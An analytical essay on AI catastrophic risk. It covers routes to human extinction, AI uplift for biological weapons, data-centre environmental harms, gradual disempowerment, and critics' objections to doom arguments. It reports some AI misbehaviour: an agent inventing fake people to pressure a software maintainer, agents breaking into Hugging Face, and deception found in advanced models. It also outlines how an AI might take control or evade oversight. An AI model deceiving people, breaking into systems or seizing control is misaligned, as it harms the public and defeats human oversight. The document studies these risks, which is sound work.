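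It would also do the most damage to other species. A nuclear winter would last for years, whereas these gases would keep the planet hot for centuries. Heat that made even the poles unliveable for humans, despite their technology, would probably kill most large animals and many plants. This comes closest to destroying most life on Earth, although microbes that thrive in heat would probably survive.

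An attacker could also combine these methods. The RAND team points out that a disease would not need to be as lethal if nuclear strikes then hit the places where people had survived. A collapse could leave so few people, with so little technology, that the next natural disaster killed them all. Combinations make extinction easier in principle, but they require the attacker to succeed at several difficult projects and to keep operating amid the destruction caused by the first.

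### What an AI system would need

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI system would need four things to cause human extinction. It would need extinction as an objective. It would need control of physical systems such as weapons or chemical plants. It would have to persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing. And it would have to keep running without people, since it would still need to kill any survivors after society collapsed.

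No public evidence suggests that any current AI system has independently developed the objective of killing everyone. This is only moderately reassuring, because a person could give a system that objective. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which carried out nerve agent attacks, wanted to kill everyone except its own members.

Current systems also have little control over the physical world. The agents that broke into Hugging Face gained access to computers, not to missiles or factories. Such break-ins would matter more if companies and armies connected more of their machinery to networks that these agents can enter.

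Deception is the requirement that current systems come closest to meeting. An agent running on Mythos 5 invented several people to pressure a software maintainer, and RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* lists deception among the warning signs researchers have already found in advanced models. But the maintainer wasn't persuaded, and deceiving one volunteer for a short time is far easier than hiding a global industry for years. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that AI would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions and evading oversight before people could lose control of it.

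AI systems can't survive without people, who provide the electricity, cooling, repairs and new chips that data centres need. RAND's researchers expected this infrastructure to shut down once a pandemic had killed enough of the workforce. To survive, a system would need capable robots to replace the workers, and factories to make more robots. This is probably the strongest physical argument against extinction in the near future, but it doesn't apply to a system whose goals don't depend on its own survival. Such a system could release a long-lasting gas into the atmosphere, where it would keep doing harm after the system shut down.

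The first requirement, intent, is open to doubt. The RAND team argued that extinction by any of its three routes would have to be intentional. But a system with some other goal might cause it through indifference, for example by altering the Earth's environment on a large scale, as ÓhÉigeartaigh suggests. Indifference could be enough if people no longer ran the world. While they still do, they would notice and resist, so the system would have to deal with them first.

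### Taking control first

The main objection to RAND's approach is that an AI system might take power by force, threats or persuasion while nearly everyone was still alive, and decide later what to do with them. Human conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. In May 1940 the Netherlands, a country of about nine million people, capitulated within a day of the bombing of Rotterdam, which had killed roughly a thousand.

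A system in that position would face few of the obstacles that RAND's researchers identified. It wouldn't have to hide its factories, because nobody could close them. It could spend decades looking for isolated communities, so they would be no safer than any others. It could order people to build the robots and power stations that would eventually replace them. If a disease left 800,000 survivors, that would only delay the system.

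The objection is correct that RAND's figures have little bearing on this case, because they concern attacks on a world that can still defend itself. But it leaves out how an AI system would gain control, which is not itself a weapon. The Dutch surrendered to a state that already had an army, an air force and millions of people willing to obey it. An AI system would have to obtain something equivalent, perhaps by taking over automated weapons or persuading people to fight for it, and then keep it against rebels and rival systems for as long as its plans took.

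An AI system that had taken control would also need a reason to kill everyone. People who could no longer threaten it might be useful to it, or not worth the trouble of killing. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) insist that each step towards extinction needs its own evidence. By their standard, an argument that AI could disempower people by taking control is not enough to show that it could cause extinction.

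So the objection does mostly turn the question into one about control. Permanent loss of control would already be an existential catastrophe, and a system might bring it about with far less killing than extinction requires. Focusing on control also changes which precautions would help. Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases and watching more closely for pandemics. These measures make sense against any attacker, human or machine, but they would do little to restrain a system that already ran the governments responsible for them.

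## Does AI make biological weapons easier to build?

An AI system could help a person cause mass casualties without taking control of anything. Experts most often name making a biological weapon as the misuse, because a disease can keep spreading long after its release. A pandemic could certainly kill millions of people, whether or not it could cause extinction. Biology is also hard to police. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious use of Google DeepMind's models, told the Irish Times in September 2026 that the information behind a bioweapon "is also used to create an antidote or a vaccine".

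Successful biological attacks have been very rare. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026) explains that few people want to commit such an attack, and those who do seldom have the expertise or resources. Dario Amodei of Anthropic fears that AI will give malicious but otherwise average people the missing expertise. Biosecurity researchers often mention Aum Shinrikyo, whose 1995 nerve gas attack on Tokyo commuters killed 13 people, far fewer than the cult wanted. They worry that good enough advice from AI would bring the next such group closer to its aim. According to the Irish Times, researchers at Cambridge found that the militant group Boko Haram had used several chatbots, partly to design explosives, which are much easier to make than a biological weapon.

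### Uplift for a novice and for an expert team

Uplift is how much an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with relying only on other resources such as search engines, textbooks and instructional videos. A chatbot can give a correct and alarming answer and still provide almost no uplift if the user would have found the same answer in a library.

For novices, uplift means completing work they would otherwise have failed at. If a novice has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success and AI makes that five times higher, the chance is still only 1 in 2,000. But there are far more novices than expert virologists, so these small chances could add up if many people tried.

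A government laboratory using AI is a different danger from a lone amateur and needs different precautions. The laboratory already has trained staff, but AI might save it time or help it design something worse than existing diseases. According to a 2026 RAND report, summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, limits on information and materials might stop an individual with few resources. States and other well-resourced groups could probably get round those limits, so the report recommends deterring them.

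### A trial in a real laboratory

The best evidence about novices comes from a randomised trial by the non-profit Active Site, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025, and 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without their usual safety filters. For eight weeks the participants worked in a physical laboratory, without human guidance, on tasks that modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence.

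The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five people without it (6.6 per cent).

AI looked more useful on the smaller steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate in 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Pooling results from all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both AI hindering novices and AI more than doubling their chance of success. The researchers added this analysis because so few people had finished the core tasks, so it deserves less weight than their planned comparison.

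### What a null result of this size can exclude

The headline result is less reassuring than it sounds, because the trial can't rule out that AI doubled the odds of success. Only nine people in the trial completed the core tasks, and Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that one or two lucky participants could have swung the comparison. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial like theirs would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a real doubling.

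The trial is strong evidence against the very large effect many people expected. Hong and colleagues planned it assuming that about 40 per cent of the AI group, or 31 people, would finish, but only four did. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result, including virologists, biosecurity experts and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. Their median prediction was that 27 per cent of the AI group would finish. The virologists did worst, with a median of 40 per cent.

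Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters how likely people were to cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent after the forecasters saw the trial's result. If a repeat of the trial found that 25 per cent succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it, their median estimate would be 0.7 per cent. That is only roughly double their first estimate, even though AI would have made success in the laboratory five times as likely, presumably because an attacker faces many other obstacles.

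The trial left out some of those obstacles, because Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials that a real attacker would have to obtain. In other ways the trial may understate the danger. It covered only novices, and a co-author writing for METR (2026) thinks that testing whether AI helps teams of experts will be substantially harder. The models it tested are also more than a year old. Four new leading models came out during the trial, and no comparable trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared.

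### Why written tests give a different picture

The latest AI models have outscored leading virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about what has gone wrong in an experiment and how to fix it. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that the virologists averaged 22 per cent on portions of the test, while the models scored between 55 and 61 per cent.

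AI also helps novices with written work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices up to 13 hours to solve biological problems on a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed the comparison. However, the blog post *Novice Uplift?* notes that accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to 17, so even with AI the novices were wrong roughly five times out of six.

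The usual explanation for the gap between results on tests and in laboratories is tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing or watching. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that making a virus takes far more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping. The trial by Hong and colleagues gives this explanation some support, because both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show what careful work looks like.

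Novices also get less out of a model than a professional tester does. On the virology test, novices using AI scored 28 per cent, about half of what the models scored alone. In the laboratory trial, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to the model. A novice may not notice a wrong answer, or think to ask the question that would have exposed it.

The models also gave a lot of bad advice. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), with colleagues at RAND and SecureBio, the non-profit that developed the virology test, re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks. They looked at a planning step that people could do entirely on a computer, where AI ought to have been most useful. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group who had asked for the right materials, but the notebooks showed that only 29 then followed a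 plan that could have worked. Twelve people succeeded at the task, which is 41 per cent of those with a workable plan and about twice the success rate that the original count would suggest.

Better models could therefore help novices more than they would if poor lab skills were the main problem, because a newer model can correct bad advice but can do only a little about poor technique. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found and handle badly written questions better. Their 41 per cent may overstate what most novices could do, because the people who found a workable plan may also have been more capable. The reanalysis still gives good reason to expect that a repeat of the trial would find more uplift, but it doesn't show how much more.

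Recent models still struggle with real laboratory decisions. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, took 20 decisions from the records of drug discovery and genomics laboratories, gave AI agents the evidence available at the time and asked what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 per cent of the criteria for a good answer. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although a one-sentence hint could show that they had the relevant knowledge. An expert could often supply that hint but a novice couldn't, so a model with this weakness might help a trained team more than an amateur. This evidence is suggestive at most, because there were only 20 tasks and each agent attempted each task once.

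### What the developers have concluded

The companies began treating their models as possibly dangerous before the trial's results were out. Bengio and colleagues report that several of them added extra safeguards to models released in 2025 because they could not rule out, through testing, that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. In July 2025 OpenAI rated its ChatGPT agent "High" for biological capability. It described the rating as a precaution and said it had no definite evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

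Anthropic publishes safety reports, called system cards, with its models. In the 2026 cards, it treats the threshold for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as reached, but not the higher threshold for help with novel weapons.

These ratings are mostly decisions about how to act when the evidence is unclear, though people often quote them as measurements of uplift. A company that can't rule out a danger has not shown that it exists. The decisions are still sensible. The METR post notes that safeguards take months to develop, so a company that waited for a trial to prove the danger would then have no safeguards ready.

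The companies are also judging their own products, and much of their evidence is understandably confidential. Outside review helps with both problems. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research*, SecureBio examined the unredacted chemical and biological part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and describes its review as the first external one of its kind.

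All of this concerns people who use AI as an assistant. An AI agent that set out to make a weapon on its own would be a much bigger change. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, published in October 2026, found no public evidence that an agent had independently started a biological weapons project, obtained biological materials for one or released a pathogen.

### Models that design biology

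The concern extends beyond chatbots to biological design models, which researchers train on biological data to produce genetic sequences or proteins. Their users are mainly scientists looking for new medicines. The models would be of little help to a novice, who couldn't judge a design or turn it into a living organism. The worry is that they could help an expert make something more harmful than anything found in nature.

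In March 2025 the US National Academies found that no available AI tool could design a completely new virus, and they knew of no data that could be used to train one to do so. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity* reports that the Academies thought existing tools could design toxins but would probably cause only local harm that way. They also thought the need to physically produce a design was a significant barrier.

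The first of those findings was soon out of date. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes work by Stanford University and the Arc Institute in which AI designed complete viral genomes, 16 of which produced working viruses that killed bacteria. RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) points out that these viruses infect bacteria, not people, and bacteria are far simpler hosts than a human body with an immune system. The experiment shows that AI can design a working virus, but not that it can design one that spreads between people, let alone one that causes a pandemic.

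The same technique has a medical use, since viruses that kill bacteria might treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure. Design models can be small compared with the systems behind leading chatbots, so a rule covering only the largest AI systems might miss them.

### Mirror-image bacteria

Mirror bacteria, the biological hazard with the widest reach, have only a loose connection to AI. In December 2024, Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists warned about them in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in the journal Science. Immune defences recognise many germs by the shapes of their molecules, so they might not respond to a bacterium built from mirror-image molecules. The organisms that normally keep bacteria in check might also be unable to attack it, so it could spread through ecosystems and cause lethal infections in plants, animals and people.

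Nobody has made a mirror bacterium. The scientists thought it would take at least a decade and large investments, and they recommended against trying unless compelling evidence emerged that it would be safe.

Their warning was about laboratory research and would apply even if AI didn't exist. AI matters here mainly because it might speed up biology in general and so shorten the decade. That inference is reasonable, but much weaker than evidence that an AI system had helped anyone make progress towards a mirror organism would be. The danger is also easier to prevent than most, because few laboratories have a reason to do the work and many of the scientists best placed to do it have asked for it to stop.

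### Defences

An attacker needs physical materials, and many laboratories order custom-made DNA from commercial suppliers. Responsible suppliers check the order and the customer. In the United States this was voluntary until 5 November 2026, when the government published a new policy. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), federally funded researchers will have to buy from approved suppliers that verify their customers and screen orders for dangerous sequences. The rules take effect in stages over 340 days.

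Biosecurity experts mostly welcomed the policy but found gaps in it. In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, NTI asks Congress to extend the rules beyond federally funded science. The government also told its standards institute, NIST, to implement the policy without giving it enough money. The rules don't apply outside the United States, although Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to sell there.

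Some suppliers want stricter rules. Jason Gammack, whose company makes synthetic DNA, complains that firms that skip screening may take customers from those that do it. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, he also warns that screening will need better technology. Most current systems compare orders with a list of known threats, and AI may produce dangerous sequences that don't closely resemble any of them.

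AI companies also screen their users, with software that detects and blocks suspicious questions and by vetting scientists who want access to the more advanced biological abilities. But nearly 90 per cent of the participants whom Zhang and colleagues studied reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards. Stricter filters would stop more of this, but they would also block more questions from students and doctors who have good reasons to ask.

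Since any one barrier can fail, RAND's report proposes nine that reinforce one another. It emphasizes detection, because several odd requests to AI companies or DNA suppliers may together reveal a plot even if each means little by itself. No company can see that pattern alone, so somebody would have to collect the warnings in one place. AI may also help with detection. The company Radical Numerics says its model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens, according to Homeland Security News Wire.

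The remaining defences work after an outbreak has begun. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab to speed up the discovery of medicines and vaccines and to prevent misuse, with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. Faster design would help, but vaccines must also be trialled, manufactured and delivered, and software can't speed up those steps nearly as much. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University therefore wants more money for preparing hospitals as well as for vaccines. That spending would be worthwhile even if the fears about AI proved exaggerated, because it would also prepare hospitals for natural outbreaks.

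## Could living things be harmed with no attack and no takeover?

AI might also do great harm without any person or machine attacking anyone. Data centres need power stations, and companies and governments may find software cheaper than staff. A more speculative argument is that an economy run by machines would slowly make the Earth unfit for living things.

### Electricity, emissions and dirty air

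Data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models, used about 415 terawatt-hours (415 billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2024, or about 1.5 per cent of world demand, according to *The Environmental Impact of AI Servers and Sustainable Solutions* (2026). The International Energy Agency, which advises governments, puts the 2025 figure at 485 terawatt-hours in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. World demand grew by only 3 per cent that year, the agency reports in *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, so data centres' share rose to about 1.7 per cent. The agency expects them to use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, around 3 per cent of world demand.

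Most of that electricity doesn't go to AI. *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026) cites an IEA estimate that the type of server best suited to AI used about 15 per cent of data-centre electricity in 2024, or 0.2 per cent of world demand. But AI's share is growing fast, and consumption at AI-focused data centres rose by 50 per cent in 2025. The energy needed for a given task has been falling at least tenfold a year, but people keep finding new tasks. Making a video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as answering a simple question.

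Generating electricity for all data centres produces about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or 0.5 per cent of the world total from burning fuel. In *AI and climate change*, the IEA expects that share to reach 1 per cent by 2030, or 1.4 per cent if AI grows unusually fast.

Some published figures are much higher. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) repeats an estimate that data centres cause 2.5 to 3.7 per cent of all greenhouse gas emissions, mostly through their electricity use. This is hard to reconcile with the IEA's numbers. Even 2.5 per cent of the carbon dioxide from fuel would be 875 million tonnes. Divided by the IEA's 415 terawatt-hours, that is 2.1 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, roughly twice what a coal-fired power station emits. The IEA's estimate may still be a little low, since it leaves out backup generators. Large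 American data centres also tend to use dirtier electricity than average. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) looked at 403 of them and found that each unit of their electricity produced about 48 per cent more carbon dioxide than the national average.

AI might cut emissions elsewhere, for example by finding methane leaks or running heating systems more efficiently. The IEA calculates that wide use of existing applications could save 1,400 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035, four times what data centres would emit in its main projection. But it sees no momentum towards this, and self-driving cars could draw passengers away from public transport. In a newer report, it estimates that AI could save about 3 per cent of the world's energy consumption by 2035, while economic growth due to AI could add 1 to 4 per cent to demand. The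 two effects might roughly cancel out, so the possible savings don't justify ignoring AI's footprint. Two IEA analysts writing in RiEnergia think people have overstated both the fear that AI will greatly accelerate climate change and the hope that it will solve it.

Power stations also harm people by polluting the air. In *Health-Informed Computing*, Han, Wu and colleagues (2024) used a US government model to estimate the health effects of pollution from data centres' electricity supply and backup generators. If demand grows quickly, they project about 1,300 deaths in the United States in 2028 and more than $20 billion in health costs. They call the national effect modest because outdoor air pollution from all sources killed about 94,000 Americans in 2019 and 4.2 million people worldwide. In the worst-affected counties, the health cost per household would be about seven times the average.

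One of the clearest local cases is Colossus 2, a data centre near Memphis that runs on its own gas turbines. Qiang, Huang and colleagues (*Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, 2026) used two satellites to show that nearby levels of nitrogen dioxide, a harmful gas, rose by about half as the turbines arrived. They estimate that the turbines cause 4.4 early deaths a year, or 8.5 using a more recent study of how pollution affects health. Nearly all the damage comes from turbines that lack a well-established device for cleaning exhaust, so the owners could prevent most of it by fitting the device.

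American developers plan 189 gigawatts of gas power for data centres, over a hundred times what this site had in May 2026. If they built all of it and it polluted at the same rate, the pollution would cause perhaps 550 to 1,100 deaths a year. The IEA expects only 15 to 27 gigawatts of such on-site power to be running by 2030.

Data centres also need water, mainly for cooling. The amount they use per unit of computing varies between US states, so the harm depends largely on where companies build them. A data centre that makes little difference in a wet region could strain supplies in a dry one.

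These health studies count only people, though pollution, warming and the loss of land and water affect other species too. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts, who gave environmental harm from AI more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The survey didn't directly count harm to animals, and $100 billion in losses would be enough to qualify as a catastrophe.

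The environmental footprint of data centres is far from catastrophic if a catastrophe means a million deaths. At 1,300 deaths a year, American data centres would take about 770 years to cause that many. Climate change could kill far more people, but data centres cause so little of it that closing them all would barely reduce the danger.

For this to change, data centres would have to keep growing for decades and run mostly on fossil fuels. If their electricity use grew by 15 per cent a year, roughly the pace the IEA expects until 2030, they would use as much by the mid-2050s as the whole world does now. This illustrates compound growth, and nobody has good grounds to forecast that the growth will last that long.

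### When the economy no longer needs people

The work those computers do could matter more than the power they use. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence over the future even if no AI system ever rebelled. On this view, economies and governments serve people partly because people vote, shop and strike, but mostly because neither can function without them. A ruler who let workers starve would soon have no taxes and no army. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has always existed.

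The process would start with companies, because as AI becomes cheaper and better than employees, a firm that keeps people in charge would lose business to firms that don't. Employers and young people would expect this and spend less on training, which would make people even less competitive. Wages make up about 60 per cent of the US economy, and a growing share of that money would go to whoever owned the machines. Most people would then have less to spend, so companies would have less reason to make what people want and more reason to supply other businesses run by AI. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and collapse before automation is complete, so a few years of rising wages would be weak evidence against a later collapse.

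Governments would be under similar pressure, because a country that kept human officials and soldiers might fall behind its rivals. Today a ruler can't carry out an order that too many soldiers refuse. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies and policed the streets with machines wouldn't face that limit. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil money and can be less responsive to their citizens. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI systems to draft and explain the laws.

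A belief that ruined everyone who held it tended to die out with them, which limited the harm. AI systems could keep spreading such a belief without any human followers.

Taxing the machines to give everybody an income would keep people fed, but it would also make them dependent on a state that no longer needed them. In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, and are perhaps even richer than today, but have little influence. In absolute disempowerment, AI businesses outbid people for land, energy and materials until many can't afford to live. Relative disempowerment could be an existential catastrophe without killing anyone, while absolute disempowerment could kill any number of people, possibly everyone.

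Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, makes part of this argument precise. Let x be the share of the world's resources that people need in order to keep working and to live as well as they did before AI. If an AI economy that cares nothing for people trades with them on those terms, it keeps 1 − x. If it refuses, it keeps everything, but without human help it produces only a fraction θ of what it otherwise could. Trading on those terms therefore pays only if

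θ < 1 − x

For example, if people need 10 per cent of resources, the AI gains from keeping them well off as long as it would produce less than 90 per cent as much without them. Even then, a much stronger AI might bargain them down to a smaller share. Once the AI needs no help from people, it will give up the 10 per cent only if it would lose more than that in a conflict with them, or if it cares about them.

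However, people might come to need far fewer resources. In Mohseni's model, if AI makes resources a hundred times as productive in human hands, people need only 1 per cent of them to match their old standard of living. An AI that cared about people even slightly might leave them that much. Mohseni finds that slight care isn't enough if the AI's goals are insatiable, so that its demand for extra resources grows without limit compared with ours. But Bostrom and his critics disagree about whether AI systems will have such goals. Mohseni also cites Matthew Barnett's opposing argument that an AI with no need of people has less reason to harm them.

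People may stay useful for longer than this suggests. The economics writer Noah Smith, whom Mohseni discusses, thinks well-paid jobs could survive even if AI were better at everything, because the supply of AI is limited. But he allows that if people can turn energy into more computing, starving humans to make more AI might be profitable.

Many economists expect AI to affect jobs much as earlier technologies did, according to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026). The record fits this view so far, since workers' share of the US economy has barely changed in over a century of automation. But earlier machines took over particular tasks and left the others to people, while Kulveit and colleagues are worried about machines that could do those other tasks too.

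The legal paper *How to Count AIs* (2026) answers that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Norway is an encouraging example because it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But Norway still needs its citizens to work, and votes protect people only while officials and police respect the result.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario includes only feedback that makes matters worse and leaves out how people would react to their own decline. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Jedlička also expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds, which would make a single worldwide decline less likely.

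This is a good reason not to treat the slide as inevitable, but it's only partly reassuring. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived, and the resistance he expects could turn violent. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, so resistance would be most effective early on, when rising wages might make it seem unnecessary.

The case for relative disempowerment is much stronger than the case for extinction. Everyone would die this way only if people lost their property, their votes and their claim on public money, and nobody with power cared enough to feed them.

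### An Earth remade for machines

Some writers argue that machines would eventually displace biological life whatever goals their makers gave them. They call the idea substrate-needs convergence because it concerns what a machine's physical material, or substrate, needs in order to last.

The argument starts from the different conditions that machines and organisms need. Making computer chips takes extreme heat and toxic chemicals, and chips run best in the cold, whereas people need oxygen, water and mild temperatures. The next premise is that machines will one day form a self-sufficient economy that mines, manufactures and repairs without human help. Their parts will vary, and those that change their surroundings in ways that help them survive and multiply will become more common, even if nobody intends it. Early microbes filled the air with oxygen in a similar way, and probably killed much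 of the life that couldn't tolerate it. The last premise is that no control system could predict and correct all the effects of so many interacting parts. Changes that help machines would therefore build up until the planet could no longer support life.

If all of this were right, most life on Earth would be destroyed. But data centres still depend on people, and the abilities that let animals feed themselves, heal and reproduce took billions of years to evolve. Even with the whole human economy supplying them, AI companies face a shortage of memory chips that the IEA expects to last until at least the end of 2027. This objection is very strong for the near future but weaker in the long run, because engineers could design robots to run mines and chip factories without waiting for machines to evolve the ability.

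Self-sufficient machines also wouldn't have to stay on Earth, since the rest of the solar system has plenty of metal and sunlight. Supporters of the argument reply that a population can't collectively decide to leave, just as an invasive species in Australia can't decide to move to another island. Leaving takes a lot of resources, so some machines would stay and multiply. That seems right, but the machines that stayed wouldn't necessarily ruin the planet. Chip factories, for example, already create the extreme conditions they need indoors, and people live nearby.

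Waste heat would be harder to contain, because nearly all the electricity a computer uses ends up as heat. But data centres would have to use about 22,000 times as much electricity as they did in 2025 before their heat equalled 1 per cent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs.

The claim that control must fail is also doubtful. Human societies have restrained dangerous impulses for generations, though not perfectly. Engineers can copy a design exactly and check the copies for errors, which leaves less variation for selection to act on than among living things. Supporters of the claim point out that a child depends on its parents and is punished for hurting others, while self-sufficient machines would have no such reason to behave. This would make control harder, but some supporters claim that control is logically impossible, which they haven't shown.

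Mohseni's model includes a more careful version of the same worry. When AI variants that keep more resources for themselves spread faster than others, a well-behaved population stays that way only while something reliably penalises misbehaving variants. Developers can penalise a system by retiring it, and customers can do so by abandoning it. People might fail to keep this up, especially once machines run the economy, but the model doesn't imply that they must.

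Machines and living things might also form a partnership. The mitochondria that power our cells descend from free-living bacteria and have lasted inside other cells for more than a billion years. Mohseni notes that most of their genes moved to the host's nucleus, which put the host in control. A partnership like that could keep humanity alive but disempowered.

Other species would be in a worse position, because they can't bargain, vote or strike. Their survival already depends heavily on human choices. But people have a selfish reason to protect some of the living world, because they need pollinators, fisheries and forests. A self-sufficient machine economy wouldn't depend on these, so that reason wouldn't apply to it.

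## Which pattern of reasoning do critics say inflates the risk?

The claim that machines must eventually displace biological life starts from a process that could happen and ends with one that has to. Critics think that better-known arguments for AI catastrophe often do something similar, only less openly. These critics include philosophers, social scientists and people who build AI. Probably none of them would endorse every complaint below, but together the complaints describe a pattern of six moves:

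1. People can conceive of a disaster, so they treat it as likely.
2. They use evidence for a weak claim ("models misbehave") to support a strong one ("models will seize control").
3. They assume that intelligence supplies whatever power the story needs.
4. They read good behaviour as concealment, so nothing counts against the story.
5. They offer analogies and parables in place of data.
6. They multiply a small probability by enormous stakes.

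Each of these moves can make someone more worried without giving them new evidence, though an argument that relies on one can still have a true conclusion.

### Treating the conceivable as likely

Forecasts about AI usually contain an "if". The philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticizes writers who later drop it, a habit he calls the "radical foreshortening of the conditional". For example, a writer might ask what would happen if machines became far more capable than people, and a few pages later discuss those machines as though they were coming.

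Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) borrow Nordmann's phrase in a review of 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk. They searched two academic databases in September 2024, discarded papers that mentioned the subject only in passing, and had at least two people read each of the rest. They found many bold claims with little support. They quote Turchin, who gave human-level AI a 5 per cent chance of arriving within a few years and assumed that it "will pose an existential risk as soon as it will be created". If human-level AI, once it existed, had a 1 in 20 chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined chance would be 0.25 per cent, not the 5 per cent that a reader could easily infer.

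Turchin could reply that posing a risk isn't the same as causing a catastrophe, and that people need safeguards ready before the system exists. Both points are fair and are good reasons to prepare early. The criticism applies only to someone who treats Turchin's 5 per cent as a forecast of disaster.

*AI Survival Stories* gives an even shorter argument, which Svarc sets out in *Defending Alignment*. Its premises are that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. The argument covers the next few thousand years, and "destroying humanity" can include drastically reducing the population, so it doesn't imply that everyone will soon be dead. The second premise is what the dispute is about, so nobody should accept it without a separate argument.

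Carlsmith is much less open to this charge because he assigns a probability to every "if". Bareis and colleagues object to such numbers too, arguing that the numbers give guesses an "aura of perceived objectivity". That is a real danger, but together the two objections fault writers both for hiding uncertainty and for stating it. When the probabilities are stated, critics can at least see which step to dispute.

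Thorstad criticizes particular estimates in his blog series *Exaggerating the risks*, which covers climate change, Carlsmith's report and engineered disease. He opens one part with the philosopher Toby Ord's remark that as biotechnology spreads, the pool of people who could misuse it grows "thousands or millions of times larger", which raises the chance that it includes someone who wants to kill everybody.

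Ord is right that the chance goes up, but how much this matters depends on the initial chance. Suppose 100 people can build a weapon today and the pool grows a millionfold, to 100 million. If one person in ten billion wants to kill everybody, the chance that the larger pool contains such a person is still only about 1 per cent. If it's one in a hundred million, the pool probably contains at least one. Ord claims only that the danger is growing, so the criticism doesn't apply to this remark, though it would apply to anyone who quoted the multiplier alone.

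There is also some evidence that pessimists don't skip more steps than optimists. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down arguments about AI from Lex Fridman's long-form interview podcast into their premises. Pessimistic conclusions had 5.85 premises on average and optimistic ones 5.47. The difference is small, and a longer argument isn't necessarily a better one. But about three-quarters of all the conclusions depended on at least one premise that the speaker never stated, so leaving out premises is hardly a fault of one side.

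### From misbehaviour to takeover

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who founded the AI start-up Mechanize, say that their critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), they respond by attacking Yudkowsky and Soares's book, arguing that the two have almost no evidence that present training methods produce "alien" motives.

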